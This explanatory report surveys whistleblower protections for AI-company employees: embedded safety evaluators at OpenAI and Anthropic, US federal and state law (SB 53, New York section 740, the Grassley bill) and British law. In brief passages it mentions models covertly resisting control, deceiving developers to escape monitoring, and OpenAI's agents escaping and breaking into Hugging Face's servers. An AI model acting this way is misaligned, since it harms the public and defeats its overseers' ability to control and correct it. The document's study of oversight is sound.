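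However, Transluce will send an unredacted report to the board's Safety and Security Committee and can raise concerns with the committee directly. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns does not give employees that option.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, starting with AI's effect on its research | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot block a report |
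| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly resist control | Redactions, and special rules for what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards success | Redactions and requests for delay |
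| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Redactions and requests for delay; its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work and that the programme as a whole fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

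The dismissed employees had predicted that evaluators would get narrower access. They were wrong in one respect, because OpenAI kept working with METR. OpenAI gave narrower access than Altman had promised, but there is no evidence that it used the dismissals to justify this. It might have limited outsiders' access anyway for security.

By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI was restricting the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

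If Meinke is right, OpenAI can keep evaluators from finding much even if it redacts nothing. But the public learned of the dispute within three weeks of the announcement, because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. Under the contracts OpenAI published in 2025, a tester would have needed permission to complain.

#### The auditors promised to the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, a deadline Reuters reported on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The promise comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with external "auditors or evaluators", so the companies may be able to count existing arrangements. OpenAI has presented its four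 assessors as part of keeping the promise, and Mowshowitz found this plausible.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors, so the first auditors may have to begin without an agreed standard. Hiring an auditor also doesn't guarantee that the public will learn what the auditor finds. An auditor who reports only to management may help a company fix its problems, but can't warn anyone outside if the company ignores them.

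### Whether evaluators make individual disclosure less necessary

An outside evaluator can lawfully examine a failed test, ask the company to explain it, compare it with other evidence and publish a conclusion under an organisation's name. A lone employee who reveals the same test breaks her NDA, and readers have to trust her interpretation of it. METR, for example, could tell the public that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence, whereas a former employee might breach an NDA by describing what that evidence was about.

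But evaluators may not know what to ask. Suppose an evaluator is checking whether a company monitored a model throughout its training. The records look complete, but an engineer remembers that a manager switched the monitor off for a weekend and filled the gap with records from another run. The evaluator will probably miss this unless the engineer speaks up. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

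According to Von Arx, only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to OpenAI employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The engineer who remembers the weekend would therefore have to let the company know she was talking to Apollo. Apollo can ask OpenAI to approve more people, but asking to speak to a particular engineer could also expose her.

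Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Some such rule is sensible, because an engineer may be mistaken or may know only part of the story. It is also less restrictive than it sounds, since a tip is useful mainly for showing the evaluator where to look. After hearing about the weekend, Apollo could ask for the original records and rely on those instead. If OpenAI refused to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo could tell readers that it had refused. Requiring approval before a conversation does more damage, because it can deter employees from giving tips at all.

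The dismissals make employees' caution easy to understand. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, its staff know that an official contact was dismissed and that he says it was because of how he did that job. They don't know what he did wrong, if anything, so they can't be sure of avoiding it. It is safest for an engineer to answer only the exact question an evaluator asks.

Companies could reduce this fear without letting staff tell evaluators everything. They could write down what employees may discuss and promise not to punish honest mistakes. They could also let any employee contact the evaluator in confidence about safety, and protect real secrets by redacting the final report. The 2024 Right to Warn letter called for an anonymous channel to an independent expert body, and embedded evaluators would be well placed to run one.

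Outside evaluators would not replace every kind of disclosure, even if they had full access and informants who spoke freely, because they answer only the questions the company has agreed to. Assessments of whether models resist control would not have covered Google's contract with the Pentagon, which Alex Turner opposed, or the race between companies that troubled Jacob Coxon. David Robinson explained his resignation from OpenAI in an essay in The Atlantic. People who resign and speak publicly can choose their subject, though an ordinary NDA still prevents them from publishing the documents that would prove their case.

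## What United States law lets employees disclose

If an American employee tells outsiders about a danger at her company, the company can dismiss her, because most American employees work at will, and it can sue her for breaking her NDA or revealing a trade secret. Several laws protect her against dismissal, lawsuits or both, depending on what she discloses and to whom, but none gives her a general right to warn the public. The constitutional right to free speech is little help, because it restrains the government and not private employers.

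### What no agreement may forbid

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates companies that raise money from investors, including private ones such as OpenAI. Its Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from acting to "impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report, or threatening to, breaks the rule. The main exception protects lawyers' confidential dealings with their clients.

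A company can break the SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers even if nobody keeps quiet as a result. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR for making witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss the investigations without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no witness whom the promise had stopped from contacting it.

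In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI under the same rule. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes their letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" people. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* reports that they complained, among other things, that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI had dropped its clause in May, but the SEC could still penalize it, as it had fined KBR even though KBR agreed to change its wording.

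Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has long worked on whistleblower laws, then asked OpenAI in a letter published by his office how many employees had sought its permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether the SEC had investigated the company. As of early December 2026, the SEC does not seem to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. That does not clear OpenAI, since the SEC often closes investigations without telling the public.

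Any fine would probably have been small for a company of OpenAI's size. Seven companies settled such charges on one day in September 2024 for just over $3 million in total, an average of less than half a million dollars each, according to a note on the rule by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023, later updated). Even the SEC's larger penalties, such as the $18 million that J.P. Morgan paid in January 2024, are minor costs for a big company.

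The rule also covers only securities violations, so it helps an employee report an AI danger only if the company misled investors about it. For example, if a company tells investors that it tests whether each model could help someone make biological weapons, an engineer who knows it skipped the test can report possible fraud to the SEC. If the company had told investors that the model was dangerous, the SEC would have no fraud to investigate.

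#### Trade secrets

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, employees cannot be held liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. They may also include the secret in a court document filed under seal, which the public cannot read. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity.

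The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR. It also doesn't cover someone who reports a danger without suspecting that anybody has broken the law. The provision does not mention claims for breach of contract, although a court might well refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who reported a crime to the police.

Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in any contract that protects their trade secrets. A company that leaves it out can still sue the employee over a trade secret, but it cannot recover its legal fees or the extra damages that courts award for wilful theft.

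#### Pay and working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. An AI company cannot lawfully forbid its engineers from comparing salaries or complaining together about working through the night to finish a safety test before a launch. They can usually take such a complaint to a reporter, as long as they don't reveal trade secrets. But the act excludes supervisors and independent contractors, and it doesn't cover a warning that a model could help terrorists, because that is not about working conditions.

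The act also restricts severance agreements, though how far is uncertain. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled that the hospital McLaren Macomb had broken the law merely by offering departing staff an agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, withdrew guidance that had applied this ruling widely. The withdrawal left the ruling in place, but a board with different members could overturn it, so a departing engineer would be unwise to rely on it.

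#### California's limits on gagging clauses

California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, also has a Labor Code that forbids employers to stop staff from disclosing their working conditions or reporting suspected violations of the law to a government agency. Since 2022, the state has barred separation agreements from preventing former employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. If an agreement contains a non-disparagement clause that could have this effect, it must also state that the employee remains free to discuss such acts.

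The employer must also give the employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline may have only just met this minimum, since a week normally contains five working days. Its lifelong ban on criticism would have broken the California rule unless the agreement included the required sentence.

The California rule would have let a former OpenAI employee speak publicly about illegal discrimination, but not call a lawful product reckless, which was closer to what Daniel Kokotajlo wanted to be free to do.

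### Dangers that break no law

Congress has usually protected whistleblowers in one industry at a time, after a scandal. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the 2008 financial crisis. Some of these statutes happen to cover AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that Sarbanes-Oxley may protect staff at publicly traded companies with AI products, but only for disclosures about matters such as securities fraud. No federal statute protects private-sector employees simply for reporting that an AI model is dangerous.

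Federal civil servants have had broader protection for decades. They can report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even if no law has been broken. A government scientist who tested a model could therefore be protected for giving a warning that might get the engineer who built the model fired.

Sayidali and colleagues discuss the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. They imagine an employee who saw the risk and told a government body before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. They think it is unclear whether any law would have protected that person. The warning would have been most useful before anyone had done anything illegal.

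One reason to tie protection to illegality is that a judge can compare an employee's report with a statute and decide whether her suspicion was reasonable. It is harder to judge whether she reasonably feared a new technology when experts disagree about it. But courts have long had to apply the danger standard to civil servants, and companies usually know at least as much about their own models as a judge does, so they could argue their side.

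### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large frontier developers" and must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and make no materially false statements about those risks.

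Because of these duties, a large AI company that releases a model without a test required by its own safety policy may now be violating SB 53. In 2025, it might have done nothing illegal. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee covered by California law who reasonably suspects such a violation can report it to a government agency, because the state's general whistleblower law covers reports of every kind of illegality. The employee could also report that the company had failed to tell the state about a serious safety incident within 15 days. LawAI considers this SB 53's major success.

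A company can still weaken its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish a justification for any important change.

#### Who may report a danger

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger without alleging that anyone broke the law. They must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the text on FindLaw. Those incidents include deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model, harm from stolen model weights, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

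It is unclear how many people this covers. LawAI thinks a court could include everyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people assigned to catastrophic risks. The broader reading is possible because the theft of model weights is one of the listed incidents. Tomek Korbak's former job at OpenAI would probably qualify. Researchers who train models, as Jacob Coxon did, might not be covered, even though they could be among the first to notice that a new model was unusually capable.

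Limiting the protection to specialists should produce better-informed reports, but other employees can't know whether they are covered until a court decides, and a court will decide only after the company has punished somebody. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the narrow definition unprecedented. The protection excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models.

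SB 53 also does not protect the staff of outside evaluators. It does not protect a company's employee who tells an evaluator something in confidence, because private organisations are not among the permitted recipients.

#### More than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars

The danger has to result from a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

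- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The threshold is based on the size of the possible harm, not its probability. Suppose one model has a 1 percent chance of helping to kill 1,000 people, and another will almost certainly kill 40. The second has the higher expected death toll, about 40 compared with 10, but an employee could plausibly report only the first as a catastrophic risk, because 40 deaths are too few. LawAI contrasts this with New York's law, which can cover serious harm to a single person.

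The single-incident rule excludes harms that add up slowly. If a chatbot encouraged hundreds of unconnected users to hurt themselves over a year, no single incident would reach 50 victims. This part of SB 53 would also have been little help to the OpenAI executive who worried about children and "adult mode".

Another exception covers risks from lawful activity by the federal government. An engineer who feared what the Pentagon might lawfully do with Gemini could not report it as a catastrophic risk, however many people it endangered. The exception covers much of what Alex Turner and Sofia Liguori objected to at Google.

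#### The anonymous channel and the remedies

A covered employee may report a catastrophic risk to her manager, a colleague whose job includes investigating such problems, California's attorney general or a federal authority. The statute forbids developers from using a contract to stop her. Large developers must also give her an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell her every month what they are doing about her report. They must share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except that an officer or director whom she accuses of wrongdoing does not receive that report.

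This is stronger than most of the companies' own policies, which let managers or compliance staff decide what the board hears. But LawAI points out that SB 53 does not expressly forbid companies from trying to identify someone who reported anonymously.

Under SB 53, an employee may use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a catastrophic risk, but she is protected from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause to believe it. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded fear may therefore have no claim under the law if the company finds out who she is and dismisses her.

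If a company punishes a covered employee, the burden of proof favours her. She has to show that her report was a contributing factor, though it need not be the main reason. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. This is a sensible rule for dismissals like those at OpenAI, because the company holds nearly all the evidence about its own motives.

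She can also ask a court to order the company to stop or reverse the retaliation while the case continues. The judge has to consider whether her treatment would frighten colleagues into silence, and the company cannot suspend the order by appealing. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers' fees. Given these provisions and the others in the Labor Code, Tech Policy Press's complaint that SB 53 lacks proper remedies seems too harsh.

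The fine for retaliation is too low to deter a large frontier developer. It is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002 percent of the minimum revenue of such a developer. A company can owe $1 million for other violations of SB 53. An employee's own lawsuit would deter a company far more than the fine for retaliation.

### New York's general law

New York's rule is broader than California's and applies to every industry. New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* sets out section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects reports of anything an employee reasonably believes is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law sets no minimum number of victims, and it covers former employees and many independent contractors, whatever their job.

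The employee may report to a supervisor or to a public body, including Congress and any of its members. Before going to a public body, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, if she reasonably expects the company to destroy evidence, or if she reasonably believes her supervisor already knows and will do nothing.

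Section 740 also protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" the dangerous activity. DeepMind's staff asked for a right to refuse work, and this protection comes closer to it than anything in SB 53. If an engineer in New York refused to help release a model that she reasonably believed could cause an epidemic, she might be able to keep her job. An engineer who refused military work because she thought it wrong to work for any army would have trouble showing a specific danger to public health or safety.

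The remedies include reinstatement, lost pay and a penalty of up to $10,000, with punitive damages if the company acted maliciously. An employee has two years to sue. A court can make her pay the company's legal fees if her claim had no basis in law or fact.

New York also passed protections specifically for AI workers, but repealed them about three months later. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's attorney general. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amended version, signed in March 2026, removed those protections. Section 740 already provides much of the same protection, so New Yorkers lost less than Californians would if their state repealed its protections.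 The amended act creates new duties for AI companies, and employees will be able to report breaches of them under section 740 once the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's Section 740 is of limited use to AI company employees as a whole, because far more of them work around San Francisco than in New York.

### The proposals in Congress

A federal law would protect people in every state. The main proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two more Republicans and three Democrats. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of three things:

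- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

Employees need only a reasonable belief that they are right. They may report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or anyone else at the company who they reasonably believe can deal with the problem. An employee who suffers retaliation could get her job back, with twice her lost pay plus interest and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration before she sought help from the government or a court.

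Under the bill, an employee would first have to complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. She would have up to six years to bring the court case, but the first complaint follows the procedure in an aviation law with a 90-day deadline, so if she waited a year to complain, she might already have lost her claim.

In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections in an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote, because Congress passes a defence bill every year.

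The third proposal is part of a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft for comment on 4 June 2026 (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft combines whistleblower protections with safety rules for the largest AI developers. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

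This exchange could leave whistleblowers worse off. If the final wording overrode SB 53's duties, a company that broke its safety framework might no longer be violating California law, and employees could no longer report it as a violation. Whether they were better off overall would depend on how much protection the federal whistleblower section gave them.

#### Where the proposals stand

None of the three proposals seems to have become law by early December 2026. PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* shows Grassley's bill still in the Senate committee where it was first sent, with no hearings on record. The amendment's fate depends on whether it stays in the final defence bill, and negotiators often drop amendments on unrelated subjects.

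The Great American AI Act had opponents in industry and in both parties from the start, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported in June that many observers expected it to fail. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced one part of it as a separate bill. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* says the bill would require independent audits and transparency reports, but does not mention whistleblowers.

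This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

#### The arguments for and against

Sen. Coons, who supports Grassley's bill, said in a statement from his office (2025) that he had long worried about how much more technology companies know about the risks of their products than regulators and the public do. Obernolte, who supports the House version, argued that protecting people who report security weaknesses is "a matter of national security". Capitol Releases lists endorsements from whistleblower groups and from organisations that campaign on AI policy.

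These arguments appeal to different people. A senator who thinks fears of extinction are absurd may still want to know if a company has left its model weights where Chinese spies can steal them. This probably helps explain why the bill has sponsors who agree on little else about technology.

An employer could reasonably object that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague for a technology whose dangers are mostly predictions. Two competent engineers can look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model is safe. If every such disagreement could be a protected disclosure, managers might be afraid to dismiss an underperforming employee who had once predicted a disaster. Requiring a reasonable belief should exclude wild predictions, but courts would need years to settle what is reasonable.

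Companies also have reason to worry that secrets shared with Congress could leak. A senator who receives a description of a model's weaknesses has no contract with the company, and the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in debate. The bill has no rules on how members must store such information or whom they may share it with. Congress could name a secure office to receive technical details and still let employees tell any member that a problem exists.

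#### Gaps that supporters want to close

Some of the most detailed criticism of the bill comes from its supporters. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object most to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They write that no other federal whistleblower law uses it, and that an employer could cite any response, however superficial, to argue that the employee was unprotected. They propose protecting reports of the danger itself.

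Saying that the whistleblower must establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response somewhat overstates the burden, since the bill requires only a reasonable belief. But the first engineer to notice a danger can't yet judge the company's response, because nobody has had a chance to respond. Read literally, the bill might therefore not protect her until her second email to her manager.

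A second weakness is that the bill provides for double back pay without saying whether this includes equity, and Gitau and colleagues call the case law thin and contested. They cite self-reported figures that put typical pay for an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If such an engineer is out of work for a year and a court doubles only her salary, she gets back about $557,000, the same amount she lost. The doubling only replaces her lost equity, and if that equity has risen in value, she is worse off than if she had kept quiet. Other damages might make up the difference, but she could not count on them when deciding whether to speak.

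Employees from abroad risk even more. Many work on visas that depend on their employer, so dismissal can force them and their families to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such whistleblowers stay and work for up to two years, or longer if the case is still open. Whistleblowers would qualify by making a credible complaint, without first winning in court, because they could otherwise be deported before the case was decided.

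They also want the bill to cover outside evaluators, reports of violations of state AI laws, and people who refuse orders they reasonably believe are illegal. A company that retaliated could owe up to 1 percent of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that would be $500 million, compared with $10,000 in California.

Gitau and colleagues also propose banning NDAs that frighten people out of making protected disclosures, as the SEC's rule does for securities violations. Grassley's bill would only stop a company from using an NDA against someone who had already made such a disclosure. The ban would probably do more good than any of their other suggestions about retaliation, because most people who are afraid of their NDA never get as far as a lawsuit.

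The proposed presumption of retaliation is harder to defend. If a company dismissed someone within 90 days of a report, a court would assume that the report was the reason unless the company proved otherwise. California already has such a rule for reports of illegality. But safety researchers raise concerns so often that the presumption would cover almost any dismissal on a safety team. The bill already makes the company prove its reasons once the employee shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, which seems enough.

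### An engineer who tells four people

A hypothetical engineer at a large AI company in San Francisco believes that the company's newest model can give a competent biologist expert help with making a weapon. The company knows about the problem. It ran every test its framework requires, published the results accurately and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. She thinks that decision was a terrible mistake, but nobody has broken the law.

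She first emails her manager. No federal law protects her, since she is neither reporting a crime nor complaining about her working conditions. Under SB 53, her protection depends on her job. If she assesses the model for dangerous abilities, she is almost certainly a covered employee, and the law lists help with a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk. If she works on making the model answer faster, she probably isn't covered, and the company could dismiss her for the email. New York law would protect her in either job.

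Next she goes to a federal agency. SB 53 protects a covered employee who tells any "federal authority", and New York's law would protect her because her manager has already had a chance to act. Grassley's bill would protect reports to a "regulatory or law enforcement agency". That wording might exclude the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models but was not set up as a regulator.

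The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives her no immunity for revealing trade secrets, because she does not suspect a violation of law. If the company sued her for revealing one, she could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation under SB 53, but she would be safer describing the danger without explaining how the model works.

If an employee reports a concern to an agency and it does nothing, she might write to a senator. New York's law and Grassley's bill both list members of Congress among the people she can report to. In California, the law might not protect even a covered employee who does this, since LawAI thinks that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. Writing to the state's attorney general would be safer, although the attorney general has no clear power to act when nobody has broken the law.

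Finally, she gives the story and some internal emails to a newspaper. None of these laws protects her. The company can dismiss her and sue her for breaking her NDA, even if everything she said was true and the danger was imminent.

| She tells | Federal law today | SB 53, if her job is covered | California, in another job | New York | Grassley's bill, if it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | No | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
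| A federal regulator | No | Yes | No | Yes, after telling her manager | Probably |
| A senator | No | Unclear | No | Yes, after telling her manager | Probably |
| A newspaper | No | No | No | No | No |

The entries for Grassley's bill are marked "probably" because she would need a reasonable belief that the company had failed to respond appropriately. Her employer studied the risk and accepted it, and would say that this response was appropriate.

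Most of the table would change if the company's published report said the model gave no useful help with biological weapons and she had test results showing that it did. The company may then have made a materially false statement, which SB 53 forbids. Whatever her job, she could report this to her manager or a government agency, because California's general law protects reports of illegality. She could show the results to an official in confidence without liability under trade-secret law. If investors had relied on the report, she could also go to the SEC. An employee who fears a danger therefore has reason to check whether the company has told the public the truth about it.

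She would still have no protection for showing the results to the newspaper. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting a disclosure to the public if the official channels had failed to act within a reasonable time, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believed that using those channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. Classified information would stay excluded. They acknowledge that this would be new in American law for private employees, but some other countries already protect public warnings about serious dangers.

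## What British and European law lets employees disclose

If the engineer in the last example worked in London instead of San Francisco, the law might protect her even if she went to the newspaper. British whistleblowing law covers dangers to health or safety even if no one has broken a rule, and it applies in every industry. The European Union's law is stronger in some ways, but it covers only breaches of EU rules.

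### Protected disclosures in Britain

The Employment Rights Act 1996 forbids employers to punish a worker for making a "protected disclosure". The worker must reasonably believe that the information she discloses tends to show at least one of the following, in the past, present or likely future:

- a criminal offence
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to the health or safety of any individual
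- damage to the environment
- sexual harassment, which a government factsheet on the Employment Rights Act 2025 lists as an addition from April 2026
- deliberate concealment of any of these.

An employee's disclosure can still be protected if she turns out to be wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable. She must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. According to the government's guidance for bodies that receive such reports, a tribunal may consider how many people the problem affects, how serious it is, whether it was deliberate and who is responsible. A warning that a widely used AI model could help terrorists should pass this test easily.

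The word "likely" could be a bigger obstacle. In Kraus v Penna, a 2004 case about legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took it to mean more probable than not. But the Act requires that people are likely to be endangered rather than harmed, so an engineer who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe might still meet the test. A drunk driver, for example, endangers the children outside a school even if he will probably miss them. No tribunal seems to have decided how this applies to AI.

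Employees can report a company's breach of any country's law. An engineer at Google's London office who suspects a breach of California's SB 53, for example, could report it as a breach of a legal obligation.

#### Whom she can tell

The engineer needs to meet only these basic tests if she tells her employer, or a lawyer while getting legal advice. She can also go to a "prescribed person", an official the government has named to receive reports on a particular subject. If she does, she must also reasonably believe that the subject is within that official's remit and that what she says is substantially true.

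*The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* names the Information Commissioner for data protection, but it does not seem to name any body specifically for AI. For dangers to the public from people's work, it names the Health and Safety Executive and local councils. Councils usually inspect offices, so the official recipient of an engineer's warning about biological weapons might be the local council. The engineer would do better to write to a member of the House of Commons, who can receive a report on any subject in the order.

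British law could also protect employees who report problems to the outside evaluators that some AI companies now give access to. If a company authorises a procedure for reporting problems to someone outside, the Act treats a report made that way as a report to the employer. So if a company let its British staff take safety concerns to METR, those reports would only have to meet the Act's easiest test for protection. SB 53 doesn't protect reports to evaluators.

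#### Going to the press

The law protects a disclosure to a journalist, or on social media, only under stricter conditions. The engineer must reasonably believe that it is substantially true, she must not be seeking personal gain, and going public must be reasonable in the circumstances. At least one of these must also apply:

- She has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.
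- She reasonably believes that her employer would punish her for telling either of them.
- There is no prescribed person for the problem, and she reasonably believes that her employer would hide or destroy the evidence.
- The problem is exceptionally serious.

The Act does not define "exceptionally serious", so a tribunal would have to decide. Help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people presumably qualifies. In any case, the engineer has already told her manager, who did nothing.

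The harder question would be whether giving the story to a newspaper was reasonable. If she used the earlier report to her manager to justify going public, the tribunal would consider how the company had responded and whether she had followed its reporting procedure. It would also ask whether she had made the company break a duty of confidentiality to someone else. Her case would be much weaker if the emails she handed over included customers' conversations with the chatbot. The ban on personal gain could also be a problem for someone who sells her story or writes a paid memoir.

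A disclosure loses all protection if making it is a crime. An engineer who revealed British military secrets in breach of the Official Secrets Act could not rely on whistleblowing law, however dangerous the project was.

If the company punishes her without dismissing her, it must show why. McDevitt (2021), a barrister at 3PB, cites a ruling that the disclosure must have been part of the employer's motivation, conscious or unconscious. The test for dismissal is stricter. The disclosure must be the main reason, and a recently hired employee generally has to prove that it was. If she wins, there is no upper limit on compensation, which matters to people paid largely in equity.

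### What DeepMind's lifetime clause cannot stop

Under section 43J of the Act, any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer is void to the extent that it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. This applies to NDAs and non-disparagement clauses, whether she signed when she joined or when she left.

The rest of the agreement remains in force. In *Daniel Rogerson v Erhard-Jensen Ontological/Phenomenological Initiative Limited* (2025), the Court of Appeal noted that an employer might still use a confidentiality clause to protect trade secrets. A DeepMind engineer could be free to reveal that a model had failed a safety test, but not to explain how Google had trained it, unless the danger could not be understood without that explanation.

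The same case involved a whistleblower, Daniel Rogerson, who had worked at a private house in London and accused its owner of abusing the staff, which the other side denies. A Singapore charity then began arbitration against him in Singapore, claiming £50,000 for breach of a confidentiality agreement. The Court of Appeal assumed, for the purposes of the appeal, that his accusations were protected disclosures, and ruled that starting such a case can itself be unlawful retaliation. It added that English courts would not enforce a foreign arbitration award that treated the agreement as a bar to protected disclosures.

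A lifetime clause mainly affects people who have already left. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes a case in which an appeal judge had "no hesitation" in finding that the law can protect a disclosure made after the job has ended. The law also covers retaliation after employment ends, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Whistleblowing detriments can still bite after the employment has terminated* (2025). A former DeepMind researcher could therefore rely on the Act years after leaving.

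The table shows how the law might apply to five hypothetical statements that a DeepMind employee with the clause makes to a journalist. In each case, the employee has already raised the subject with a manager.

| Statement | Could the clause still apply? |
|---|---|
| "Our new model gave expert help with a biological weapon in testing, and managers released it anyway." | Probably not, because this is information about a danger |
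| "The company hid a failed test that the law required it to report." | Probably not, because this is information about a breach of the law |
| "An army is using our model to choose targets, and the tests show that it often mistakes civilians for soldiers." | Perhaps not, though a tribunal might disagree that the facts show a danger |
| "The company's published safety policy is too weak." | Probably, unless she adds facts that show a danger |
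| "It is wrong to sell AI to any army, even lawfully." | Yes, because this is a moral opinion |

The Act protects disclosures of information, and in 2018 the Court of Appeal held in Kilraine v Wandsworth that a disclosure must contain enough facts to show one of the listed problems. A statement like "This company is reckless" contains almost no facts, so the clause can still be enforced against most general criticism.

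Sofia Liguori said publicly that DeepMind's technology would no longer have a net positive effect on society, which was an opinion. But she also said that people had warned Google that Project Nimbus could facilitate human rights violations. The Act covers danger to "any individual", including people abroad, and it can protect someone who draws attention to facts that are already public. She had also tried to persuade executives before speaking publicly. She could at least argue that her statement about the warnings was a protected disclosure, although Google would reply that a cloud contract does not by itself show that anyone is in danger.

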